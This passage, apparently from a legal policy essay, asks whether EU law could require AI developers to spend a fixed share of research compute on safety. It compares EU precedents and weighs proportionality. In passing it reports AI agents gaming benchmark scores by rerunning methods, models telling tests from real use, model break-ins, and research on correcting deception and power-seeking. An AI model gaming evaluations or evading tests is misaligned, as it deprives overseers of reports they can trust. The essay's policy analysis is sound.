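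The French Community replied that the media regulator had examined two drafts and consulted the industry. It added that companies that found no suitable project could pay the film centre instead. Supporters of the rules also argued that companies had three years to meet each contribution, and that the law required a later study of the rates and the market's capacity. The government expected no company to reach the 9.5% bracket soon.

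The Belgian Constitutional Court rejected most of Netflix's objections. Its press release on the ruling, *La Cour rejette la plupart des critiques de Netflix* (2026), explains that member states have wide discretion over the level of such contributions. The judges accepted the top rate, even though it is higher than in most other member states, and the requirement that at least 35% of a company's investments go to French-speaking Belgian works. At the top rate, that share is about 3.3% of turnover, close to the 3% in the Spanish case, and leaves about 6.2% for other European works.

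Unlike the Court of Justice in UTECA, the Belgian judges listed among the standards they applied the freedom to conduct a business under Article 16 of the Charter, including a company's right to use its own resources. The ruling is some evidence that a compulsory spending share can be compatible with Article 16. But it does not bind the EU courts, and national legislatures have unusually wide discretion in cultural policy.

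The Belgian Constitutional Court referred five questions to the Court of Justice. None of them concerns the 9.5% rate, but two would have close equivalents under a safety share:

- Netflix wants credit for buying the rights to finished films, while the decree counts only money spent before a film exists. An AI developer might similarly want credit for buying a finished safety tool instead of researching one.
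- Netflix also wants credit for contributions that other member states impose on it. The same problem would arise if California or the United Kingdom introduced a safety share of its own and a provider wanted to count one experiment twice.

The French Community's second option, paying into a fund, would help AI developers that run out of good experiments, because the specimen rule gives them no alternative. In its guidelines on the directive, which the Belgian Constitutional Court quotes, the Commission recognises that direct investment takes a company more effort than a simple payment and depends on which projects are available. An optional payment also looks less like a tax than the compulsory levy does.

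Member states can make such a payment compulsory. Pekic (2022) reports in *Court* that the Court of Justice allowed a Portuguese charge on pay-television operators that finances film and audiovisual works. A national levy for AI safety research would avoid the treaty's limits on EU taxes, although the AI Act may leave member states little room to introduce one.

### Storage for carbon dioxide

Article 23 of the Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024 requires oil and gas producers to help create sites where industry can inject carbon dioxide underground. Together they must provide capacity for at least 50 million tonnes a year by 2030. Unlike the film contributions, this duty comes from an EU regulation, which is based on Article 114, like the AI Act.

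The law divides this total according to each company's oil and gas output in the EU between 2020 and 2023:

required capacity = 50 million tonnes × (the company's output ÷ the output of all obliged companies)

A company with 4% of that output must therefore provide 2 million tonnes a year. It can develop a storage site itself, cooperate with other producers or make an agreement with a specialised developer. The Commission named 44 companies in a decision of May 2025. The six largest contributors, including Italy's Eni and Poland's Orlen, account for 25.7 million tonnes, according to Argus Media.

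IOGP Europe (2025), which represents oil and gas producers, called the duty an "unprecedented investment obligation under EU law". If so, the EU had no precedent for a compulsory safety share before 2024, but it has one now. It has used its internal-market power to make private companies pay for something society needs and they were not building fast enough.

The formula for carbon storage could be adapted to AI. Suppose the EU wanted 300 units of safety research a year from three providers with 1,000, 300 and 200 units of research compute. Their shares would be 200, 60 and 40 units, or 20% of each provider's compute, as under the specimen rule. If all three then doubled their compute, the same 300 units would be only 10% of their combined compute.

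Using a past base year can also place obligations on companies that have since left the business. Wintershall Dea appeared on the Commission's list with a large obligation although it had already sold its oil and gas production business. AI companies grow and merge much faster than oil companies, so a formula based on compute from several years ago would soon produce obligations that no longer fit the companies. The specimen rule avoids this by using the current year.

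The biggest difference is that the producers have to deliver a result. A company that finds a cheap storage site can spend less than its competitors and still comply, and engineers can measure how much carbon dioxide a site can take. But a company may try hard and still fail. Thommessen's *Net-Zero Industry Act (NZIA)* cites a May 2026 Commission report finding that the companies' plans add up to at most 29 million tonnes by 2030, or 58% of the target. IOGP Europe blames technical, regulatory and logistical barriers that the law does not account for. An AI developer could not make this complaint about the specimen rule, because a company with enough useful projects can always use the compute, even if the research fails.

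Twelve of the producers brought 15 court actions in October 2025, according to the London School of Economics. A notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, states that one company has asked the General Court to annul both the decision that lists the companies and the delegated act that determines who is obliged. The company also wants the court to declare Article 23 itself inapplicable. Two companies, abbreviated on EUR-Lex as EMPN and MEEG, are seeking the same in a separate case.

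These companies could sue quickly because the Commission's decision names them. If a minimum safety share applied to a similar list of named AI developers, they could challenge it soon after adoption, without waiting for a fine. That might suit both sides, since the Commission would also learn early whether the rule was valid.

No judgment in these cases is known yet. *Article 23 On Trial* (Ardiff, Biro and Druet, 2026), a brief published by organisations that support the duty, describes the duty as the EU's first large-scale measure to create a market for carbon storage. Bellona Europa's *Article 23 Brief* mentions another brief, written by a related group, that defends the legal basis and proportionality of Article 23. These are the pending cases that matter most for a safety share. If the judges hold that Article 114 cannot support a duty to invest, the specimen rule would lose its most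 likely legal basis. But if the producers win only because the Commission calculated a share incorrectly, the duty itself would remain in force.

### The bill for cleaner wastewater

The 2024 directive on urban wastewater requires larger treatment plants to add a stage that removes traces of chemicals, known as quaternary treatment. Under Article 9, producers of medicines and cosmetics must finance at least 80% of the cost of this stage. The minimum is therefore a share of the treatment cost rather than of a company's resources.

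Each company's share of the cost depends on how much of its substances ends up in the wastewater and how hazardous they are. If the extra treatment in a country costs EUR 100 million a year and producers pay EUR 80 million of that, a company that causes 5% of the pollution, adjusted for hazard, pays EUR 4 million. It can pay less, or even nothing, if it switches to ingredients that break down quickly. Companies whose products contain less than one tonne of the relevant substances a year are exempt.

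The specimen rule gives no such reward, because it does not depend on how dangerous a provider's models are. The wastewater formula is closer to one of the alternatives, the risk-proportionate duty, although chemists can measure a pollutant in water far more reliably than anyone can measure the danger of an AI model.

The legal basis is different too. The directive is based on the EU's environmental powers, and EurEau's *General Court of the European Union dismisses lawsuits* (2026) links the 80% to the polluter-pays principle, which Article 191(2) of the treaty applies to environmental policy. The treaty has no corresponding principle for AI, so a defender of a safety share could argue that companies should pay for the risks they create but could not rely on that idea as a legal rule.

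The directive could be more useful as a model for the levy. Producers pay organisations set up to carry out the duty on their behalf, and these organisations pass the money on for treatment. AI developers could finance a common body that pays outside researchers. Supporters might argue that the payment would not be a tax, since the money would not enter a public budget. No court has decided whether this argument would work under Article 114, and it would be risky if the law fixed the payments and obliged every provider to join.

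On 18 February 2026, the General Court dismissed the first lawsuits against the directive, brought by pharmaceutical and cosmetics companies and their associations, without ruling on their substance. Renewable Matter reports that the claimants could not show an individual interest because the directive does not name them. EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical association, responded that important questions about the directive's validity remain open.

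Two other cases could still answer them. Poland, which did not have to show an individual interest, has sued in the Court of Justice (C-193/25). It argues that the directive singles out two industries although other products release the same substances, and that the costs are excessive (Cuatrecasas' *The impact of Wastewater Directive on pharmaceuticals and cosmetics*). In Ireland, two associations of medicine producers challenged the planned national rules, and a High Court judge referred questions to the Court of Justice on 20 May 2026 (McCann FitzGerald's *Is the polluter paying?*).

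DLA Piper's *Legal challenge to the UWWTD's new extended producer responsibility regime* (2026) notes that the Irish case began before the directive had become national law. AI developers could not easily bring a similar case if an EU regulation set a minimum share of spending on safety research, because the regulation would not need national rules that they could challenge.

Poland's equal-treatment argument could also apply to a safety share. The specimen rule likewise singles out providers of models with systemic risk, although smaller developers and businesses that use AI models can also cause harm. If Poland wins on this point, Parliament and the Council would need evidence that these providers account for most of the danger. The AI Act's compute threshold helps with this, but it has always been a rough measure.

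### Studies before a product can be sold

Unlike the film, carbon and wastewater duties, two other EU laws require research. Both are based on the treaty article that became Article 114.

The first is the Paediatric Regulation of 2006. Doctors often had to give children medicines that companies had tested only on adults. A company that wants to sell a new medicine must now agree a *paediatric investigation plan* with the European Medicines Agency. The plan sets out the studies in children, the age groups and the timetable. The company must include the results in its application for authorisation, unless the agency has waived or deferred the studies. The agency can waive them if, for instance, the disease occurs only in adults. The EU's current reform of its medicines law is due to replace the regulation.

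Companies do not have to spend a minimum amount. Two companies with the same budget may have very different obligations if one's medicine needs a single small trial and the other's needs several large ones. The agency can also look beyond the use a company has chosen. In *Nycomed Danmark* (T-52/09, 2011), the manufacturer of an ultrasound contrast agent for imaging the heart wanted a waiver because it planned to sell the product to diagnose an adult disease. The agency refused because the product could also reveal heart defects in children, and the General Court upheld the refusal.

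As a reward, a company that completes its whole plan can usually obtain six more months of the protection that keeps cheaper copies off the market after the patent ends. For a medicine with yearly sales of EUR 600 million, this protects about EUR 300 million of sales. The company receives the extension even if the studies show that the medicine does not work in children, provided the results appear in the product information.

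This arrangement suits safety research well, because a negative result can be as useful as a positive one. If a provider finds that a method for detecting deceptive models fails, other developers should know. But the reward would be hard to reproduce, because AI developers protect their models mainly through secrecy and a longer patent would be worth little to them. The EU could offer a presumption of compliance, as a revised Code of Practice might, or lower supervisory fees, but neither is likely to be worth hundreds of millions of euros.

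The AI Act also lets providers assess their own models and release them without prior authorisation, so the Commission cannot withhold approval until a provider has finished its studies. Copying the paediatric system would mean introducing prior approval for the most capable models, a much larger change to the Act than adding a minimum spending percentage.

The second law is REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it and submit information about its properties. The testing requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Under the principle of "no data, no market", a company that has not registered a substance may not sell it.

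In *S.P.C.M.* (C-558/07, 2009), a French polymer manufacturer and other companies challenged part of this system. Polymers, such as plastics, are long chains of small molecules called monomers. REACH exempts polymers from registration but requires companies to register the monomers bound inside them above certain quantities. The companies considered this pointless, because a bound monomer no longer behaves as a separate substance, and they complained about the cost of finding out what imported polymers contained.

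The Court of Justice upheld the duty. It accepted that information on monomers helps to protect health and the environment, including from risks that arise after the monomers become part of a polymer. It also noted that the duty applied only above a minimum quantity and that companies could share information to reduce their costs. The burden was therefore not manifestly disproportionate. The judgment shows that the EU can make companies pay for knowledge about their products' risks, even if they doubt that it is useful.

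REACH handles shared costs better than the specimen rule does. Companies that register the same substance normally register it jointly. If a study costs EUR 300,000 and six companies need it, each might pay EUR 50,000. Several AI developers could also study a common flaw together, but the specimen rule would give them no reason to. A provider that owed 200 units of safety compute and saved 30 through a joint project would have to use those 30 on something else to comply.

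Most tests under REACH are routine. The regulation lists the properties a company must investigate, such as toxicity or how long a substance persists in the environment, and laboratories follow standard methods. If authorities suspect a risk that these tests do not cover, they can demand further studies, but they must identify the substance and the concern. This power is comparable to ordering an AI provider to study one flaw in one model. It does not extend to research on questions the authorities have not yet identified.

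### How near the precedents come

| Duty | Input or result | Link to the company's own contribution to the harm | Is the output defined and checkable? | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film investment | Input: a share of revenue | None required | Yes, films of a defined type | Usually rights in the films |
| Carbon storage | Result: injection capacity | Past oil and gas output | Yes, in tonnes | Possible income from storage |
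| Wastewater | Input: a share of the treatment bill | Quantity and hazard of its substances | Yes, cleaner water | No direct reward |
| Paediatric studies | Result: a completed plan | Tied to the company's own medicine | Yes, the agreed studies | Market access and longer protection |
| REACH | Result: a set of data | Tied to its own substance and tonnage | Yes, mostly standard tests | Market access and shared costs |
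| Specimen rule | Input: a share of research compute | Research compute, as a rough guide | Only if the law defines safety research | Results it can use in its products |

The film duty is the nearest precedent because, like the proposed duty on AI developers, it requires companies to spend a percentage of their own resources. It also shows that the law can make companies spend money on solving a problem they did not cause, since broadcasters did not endanger the Basque or Catalan language. AI developers do create the risks that safety research would address.

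But the film duty comes from national law, so it cannot show that the EU has the power to impose a safety share. The carbon duty provides an EU precedent for now, subject to the pending cases. Like the specimen rule, it also counts a company's activity as a whole. Its link to the harm is much firmer than the specimen rule's, though, because burning a tonne of oil releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide, while a unit of research compute may produce a dangerous model, a harmless one or none at all.

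A provider would object to the comparison mainly because the outputs differ. A broadcaster that spends its 5% gets a film, which counts whatever its quality, whereas a safety team can use 200 units of compute and produce nothing that outsiders can inspect. The two laws on studies avoid this problem by specifying the questions in advance, so a regulator can check the answers. But they set no spending share, and a company's duty ends once it has submitted what the regulator asked for.

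The specimen rule would therefore combine three elements that EU law has so far kept separate: a fixed percentage, as in the film quotas; an EU-wide duty to invest, as in carbon storage; and a duty to produce knowledge, as in the laws on medicines and chemicals. The combination would not be unlawful merely because it lacks an exact precedent, since the carbon storage duty was itself new in 2024. But Parliament and the Council could not justify the 20% figure by pointing to an existing rule. They could bring the rule closer to existing duties by requiring each project to have a stated question and a written result, even when the experiment fails. An auditor could then check that the provider had done the research without judging whether it succeeded.

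## Whether a fixed share would be suitable, necessary and balanced

A court reviewing the specimen rule's proportionality would ask whether the rule is suitable for its aim, whether it is necessary (or a less restrictive rule would work equally well), and whether its benefits justify its burden. Under the lenient review that the EU courts apply to economic legislation, the rule would probably pass, provided that Parliament and the Council could justify the 20% figure. A provider would have its best chance of defeating the rule on necessity, because rules that cost providers less may work just as well for the safety problems that researchers understand best.

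### What developers spend on safety now

The specimen rule would add little to safety if providers already devoted a fifth of their research compute to it, but outsiders don't know whether they do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, based on public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. None of the indicators measures the share of compute or money that a company devotes to safety.

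The index mentions that OpenAI committed USD 7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK's AI Security Institute created. It also mentions that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, has promised USD 25 billion for curing disease and making society resilient to AI. Neither figure shows how much of its own compute OpenAI uses for safety research.

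*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tries to estimate safety's share of research from publications. It covers 59 blog posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind, which an AI model sorted by title. Safety's share of these publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. But the count missed many safety articles that Anthropic publishes on a separate blog. Companies also keep most of their work on improving models secret, so safety makes up a larger share of their publications than of their research as a whole.

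Outsiders can at least estimate a developer's total computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025, and that research and training took about half of the company's compute that year. On those figures, the specimen rule would have required the equivalent of about 174,000 H100s for safety. The margin of error in the total alone gives a range of about 125,000 to 219,000, so the AI Office would need the company's own records.

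Because data are lacking, a provider could argue that nobody has shown a shortfall. Parliament and the Council could reply that a legal minimum is useful even for a company that already meets it, because it would prevent the company from later cutting its safety research below that level. OpenAI's 20% pledge shows that a voluntary promise guarantees little.

### What extra compute can buy

Suitability also depends on whether more compute produces more safety. The best recent evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley. They had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, flattery of users and power-seeking.

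For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. It then tried again, using the results that the other agents had posted. The score came from three to five public tests of the problem. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect result the method had covered:

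gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model's score rises from 40 to 85 out of 100, the method has closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the results of the three tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on two tests and ignoring the third. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

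According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems the people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is unfair to the people. They could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents could pick the best of about 150 attempts.

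In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had the full training.

A government defending the specimen rule could cite this study as evidence that compute can now directly produce safety improvements. A few years ago, extra chips might have sat idle because there were too few people to design experiments.

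A provider could use the same study against the rule, because the improvements were cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about USD 4 an hour and paid their human researchers USD 150 an hour. At those rates, five agents cost USD 960 for 48 hours, less than one person for eight hours, though the agents also need chips to train the models. If a company can greatly reduce a known problem for so little, it is hard to see why it needs to devote a fifth of its research compute to safety.

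The study's limits weaken this objection. The agents worked only on problems that existing tests can measure. They had nothing to optimise for undiscovered failures or for research whose results are hard to judge. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They warn that some serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so testing each idea would take far more compute. In that case, they expect alignment (making models behave as intended) to progress more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

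The case for a large minimum therefore depends on the harder problems, where there is less evidence that compute helps. The rule could still pass the suitability test, because a measure can be suitable if it contributes to its aim without achieving it alone, and a legislature may act on a reasonable forecast.

### Ordinary work under a safety label

A minimum share helps only if companies do more safety research to meet it. Suppose a provider has a research compute budget of EUR 10 billion and spends 4% of it on safety. If it reclassifies EUR 1 billion of product reliability work as safety research, its reported share rises to 14% even though it does no additional research.

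Such a reclassification would often be plausible. The ten problems in the automated-researcher study include making false claims about a source and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Customers want a model that does neither, so a company would work on both problems anyway. If the law excluded all work with commercial value, it would also exclude some of the most useful safety research.

Safety research can also speed up capabilities research. An AI agent that designs good experiments on deception can probably learn to design good ones on making models more powerful. A provider could use its safety share to build such agents and then use them to develop its next product. The legislature could reply that the agents are still available for safety research, but the gap between safety and capabilities would not close if both kinds of research accelerated equally.

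Lax definitions would create legal as well as practical problems. In *Hartlauer* (C-169/07, 2009), Austria required new dental clinics to prove that there was a need for them but let group practices open freely, although they offered the same services. The Court of Justice held that a restriction is suitable only if it pursues its aim consistently and systematically, which the Austrian rule did not. The case concerned national law, but a provider could use the same argument against a safety share that counted relabelled product work but excluded real research done by hand.

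Compute is also easy to waste. In the automated-researcher study, a monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had rerun an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. All 26 would count as safety research under the specimen rule. A company could also give its safety teams old chips, or time that other teams could cancel at short notice. This would count towards the minimum share but make long experiments impossible.

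Even so, compute is probably a better measure than headcount as agents take over more of the work. A law based on staff would count the 28 human researchers in the study but none of the agents that outperformed them. The law could also give providers credit at a fixed rate for human work that compute doesn't measure, such as choosing the ten problems and checking the tests. For example, it could count a euro spent on safety staff the same as a euro spent on compute.

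### How much uncertainty the precautionary principle allows

Parliament and the Council could not prove that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, or that more safety research would prevent one. The precautionary principle would help with the first problem, because it allows EU institutions to act against a serious risk before science has established that the risk is real.

*Pfizer*, the case about antibiotics in animal feed, shows how this works. Farmers gave animals virginiamycin to make them grow faster, and a related antibiotic was important in human medicine. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm, but the Council banned the additive.

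The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld the ban. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, distinguishes a scientific and a political part of its reasoning. In the scientific part, the court required the institutions to have a risk assessment before they act, based on independent expert advice and as thorough as the circumstances allow. They may depart from that advice if they give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. The political part concerns how much risk society should accept, and here the court gave the institutions broad discretion. It gave weight to the fact that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible, and it rejected the idea that the Council should have waited for more studies.

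The treaty mentions the precautionary principle under environmental policy, but the judges in *Pfizer* also applied it to public health. No EU court is known to have applied it to AI models, though it should cover a risk of large-scale harm to people's health or safety.

The evidence would probably meet the standard. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts wrote, found that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so pre-release tests may miss dangers. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which became public in July 2026, show that at least some of the risk is more than conjecture.

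The precautionary principle is less useful for justifying the choice of measure. In *Pfizer*, the judges could easily see how banning a feed additive reduced the danger, because the ban removed one source of antibiotic resistance. The link is less clear for a safety share, which would pay for research that may fail. Even when the danger is uncertain, the legislature must explain why the measure should help and why it needs to be this large.

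Two judgments of May 2018 on pesticides and bees show the difference. In one, the General Court upheld EU restrictions on three neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides. The Commission had a risk assessment from the European Food Safety Authority, which found many gaps in the data and high acute risks to honeybees from several uses. The Court of Justice confirmed that judgment in 2021, as reported in Agence Europe's *Commission’s decision to restrict use of three bee-killing neonicotinoid pesticides was justified*.

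On the same day in 2018, however, the General Court annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not first assessed their impact, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Even under the precautionary principle, the Commission had to weigh the consequences of acting against those of doing nothing.

Parliament and the Council do not always need a formal impact assessment, but a safety share adopted without any study of its effects would be open to the same criticism. *Case Law*, a summary of pesticide judgments by the law firm Cuatrecasas, states that public health, safety and the environment take precedence over economic interests, but that precautionary measures must still be proportionate and must not discriminate.

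### Whether a milder rule would work as well

A provider can win on necessity only by naming an alternative that is both less restrictive and equally effective. There are five obvious candidates.

*Release conditions* would prohibit a provider from releasing a model until it had shown, for example, that the model does not evade monitoring. They target the danger more directly than a budget rule, and a provider with a safe model would have no further duty. But they are not always milder. A provider whose model failed the test could not release it, whereas under the specimen rule the provider could keep selling the model and move some compute to safety research.

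How well release conditions work also depends on the quality of the tests. In its review of the break-ins by its own models, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, but it still finds the most worrying behaviour hard to identify before release. A release condition doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, unless the law extends it to them.

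Companies have made similar promises voluntarily, and some have withdrawn them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind first wrote in its safety framework that it *would* halt development or release in certain cases, then that it *might*, and has included no such commitment since the third version. Anthropic and Meta also weakened their promises. A binding condition would solve this problem, so the retreat supports legislation in general rather than a spending rule in particular.

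*Outcome targets* are the best alternative a provider could propose. The law could require a model to reach a certain score on tests of deception or resistance to misuse, and let the company decide how to reach it and how much to spend. The automated-researcher study suggests that a company might meet such a target for very little money. For problems that existing tests measure well, a target would therefore be much less restrictive than the specimen rule, and probably more effective because it requires the improvement itself.

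However, a target needs a reliable test. When the agents in the study optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. A regulator would have to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly. No test exists for unknown failures. The Future of Life Institute found no public plan from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind that sets a numerical limit on the risk of losing control of a model. A legislature would struggle to set such a limit when the leading companies have not published one.

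The specimen rule is therefore easiest to defend as a way to fund research for which nobody can set a target yet. This is also an argument against its current wording, which lets a provider spend the entire 20% on problems that already have good tests.

*A risk-proportionate duty*, which sets no figure, would spare a provider whose models turn out to be harmless. But the AI Office's small evaluation unit would have to check each provider's assessment of its own risks.

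The legislature may prefer a rule that is easier to supervise. In *Commission v Italy* (C-110/05, 2009), which concerned a ban on motorcycles towing trailers, the Court of Justice accepted that a state may protect road safety through general and simple rules that drivers understand and the authorities can easily enforce. Italy did not have to show that every trailer was dangerous. A fixed percentage is similarly simple, although safety research is hard to define.

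*Disclosure* restricts companies least. If investors, customers and employees could compare the share each company spends on safety, those with the lowest shares might raise them. A provider could fairly ask why the EU did not try this first, since nobody knows the current shares. But publicity may be too weak if a company gains more from a faster release than it loses from a bad reputation. The *AI Safety Index* has graded developers publicly several times, and over the same period several of them weakened their commitments. This is only modest evidence that publicity is too weak, because the index does not compare safety budgets.

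*Public funding* would place no restriction on providers. It could pay for much of the automated-researcher study, which used small open models and software that Anthropic has released. Outside researchers could not have run the experiment on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, because they do not have that model. Public money is therefore a good substitute for some safety research, but not for research on unreleased models. It would also make taxpayers pay to reduce a danger that companies create, which a court would be unlikely to require.

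None of these alternatives clearly matches the specimen rule on its own. A provider would do better to propose a package of outcome targets for known problems, disclosure of safety shares, and public funding for basic research. It could argue that the package would produce more safety and leave companies in control of their budgets. This argument might succeed under strict review, but under lenient review the legislature would only have to give a sensible reason for doubting it, such as the lack of tests for the most serious failures.

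### The burden on two providers

The third step is to weigh the burden against the benefit. The burden can fall unevenly, as two hypothetical companies illustrate. Provider A is a large, profitable technology company, and Provider B is a small developer that spends two-thirds of its turnover on research compute.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly turnover | EUR 40 billion | EUR 300 million |
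| Research compute | EUR 10 billion | EUR 200 million |
| Current safety research | EUR 400 million (4%) | EUR 20 million (10%) |
| Required under the specimen rule | EUR 2 billion | EUR 40 million |
| Amount to move | EUR 1.6 billion | EUR 20 million |
| Amount to move, as a share of turnover | 4% | 6.7% |
| Cut in other research | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| Maximum fine under the AI Act | EUR 1.2 billion | EUR 15 million |

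These figures assume that total research compute stays the same. If the companies wanted to keep all their other research, Provider A would have to buy EUR 2 billion of additional safety compute and Provider B would have to buy EUR 25 million.

For both companies, the maximum fine is 75% of the amount they would have to move to safety research, but complying could still cost them less than the fine because they keep the results of the research. Provider A would have to move EUR 1.6 billion, so its maximum fine is EUR 1.2 billion. If the safety research is worth half as much to the company as the projects it replaces, complying costs it EUR 800 million.

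The maximum fine therefore deters both companies only if safety research is worth more than a quarter as much as the projects it displaces. This threshold assumes that the Commission always finds the breach and imposes the maximum. If the companies expect a 50% chance of escaping the fine, the research must be worth more than 62.5% as much as those projects.

Higher fines are one solution. A fine of one and a half times the shortfall would be EUR 2.4 billion for Provider A and EUR 30 million for Provider B, or 6% and 10% of turnover. Both are within EU competition law's 10% limit, but the fine would be heavy for a small company that had tried to comply. The EU's emissions trading scheme has a better solution. A company without enough allowances pays a penalty and must still hand in the missing allowances the following year. The EU could likewise require providers to make up the missing research,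 so that they could not pay a fine instead.

Provider B has good reason to complain of unequal treatment. It already devotes a larger share to safety than Provider A, yet it would have to redirect more money to safety relative to its turnover, because research makes up a much larger part of its business. A minimum of 5% of turnover would require the same EUR 2 billion from Provider A but only EUR 15 million from Provider B, which already spends more than that.

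Turnover is a poor measure of danger, however. A laboratory with EUR 1 billion of research compute and no customers would not have to spend anything on safety research under a rule based on turnover, although it might be developing the most dangerous model. Research compute reflects the risk better. A court would probably accept that as an objective reason for the specimen rule, even though the rule is harder on Provider B.

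Provider A's best argument on the overall balance is that it would have to multiply its safety research by five, and nobody has shown that there are enough worthwhile experiments. The problem gets worse as companies grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If Provider A's research compute also quadrupled in a year while prices stayed constant, its required safety research would rise from EUR 2 billion to EUR 8 billion. The public would also lose something, because some of the displaced research might have led to better medicines or cheaper services.

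The legislature's best argument is that the possible harm is far greater and might be impossible to undo. *Pfizer* and the neonicotinoid case suggest that judges accept large commercial losses to protect against a serious and well-documented risk. This argument justifies a substantial burden, but it supports 15% or 25% as well as it supports 20%. The legislature would still need evidence for its figure, just as the Council needed evidence for its cotton subsidies.

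### Changes that would make the rule easier to defend

Five changes would answer most of these objections without abandoning a fixed minimum.

The first is a *risk trigger*. The law could require 5% from every provider in the AI Act's upper tier and 20% from those whose models show particularly dangerous capabilities, such as working unsupervised for days or breaking into protected computers. If Provider B's models had none of these capabilities, its 10% would be enough. Independent evaluators would have to do the testing, since a company testing its own models would gain by overlooking dangerous capabilities. Because tests can miss a danger, the higher share should also apply above a set amount of training compute unless the provider can show that its model is safe enough. This would bring the rule closer to the risk-proportionate duty while keeping a figure that the AI Office can enforce.

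The second is *credit for shared research*. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment on flattery without the forum in which the agents read each other's results, and the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They ran each version only once, so the difference may be partly chance, but it suggests that agents achieve more with the same compute when they share results. The law could let companies count contributions to a joint project, but each company should count only its own. If ten companies each paid EUR 10 million and all of them claimed the full EUR 100 million, EUR 900 million of the required research would be counted but never funded. A bonus would be safer. If each euro of published research counted as EUR 1.10, Provider A could meet its EUR 2 billion minimum with about EUR 1.82 billion.

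An *alternative way to comply* would help a provider that has run out of useful experiments. The provider could pay the shortfall into an independent research fund, give outside researchers access to its models and chips, or prove to an auditor that it has taken all reasonable steps. The last option resembles the defence that the Court of Justice valued in *UPC Telekabel*. Most companies would probably still prefer to do their own research, because they can use the results.

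A *phase-in* would give companies time to find good projects and hire people to supervise them. The minimum could start at 8% and rise by four percentage points a year to 20% in the fourth year. With constant budgets, the amount Provider A would have to move would start at EUR 400 million and rise by EUR 400 million a year to EUR 1.6 billion. Provider B would have to move nothing in the first year, EUR 4 million in the second, EUR 12 million in the third and EUR 20 million in the fourth. If companies disclosed their safety shares beforehand, the legislature could still correct the minimums.

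Finally, the law needs a review clause. Segnana notes that when the Council banned antibiotics in animal feed, it described the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further investigation. A minimum safety share would be adopted under similar uncertainty, in a field that changes much faster. Every two years, the Commission could report on how much new research the rule had produced, how much of the reported spending was relabelled product work, and whether models had improved on tests their developers had not seen. The minimum could expire after six years unless Parliament and the Council renewed it. They could also replace the spending duty with an outcome target for any problems that could be reliably tested by then.
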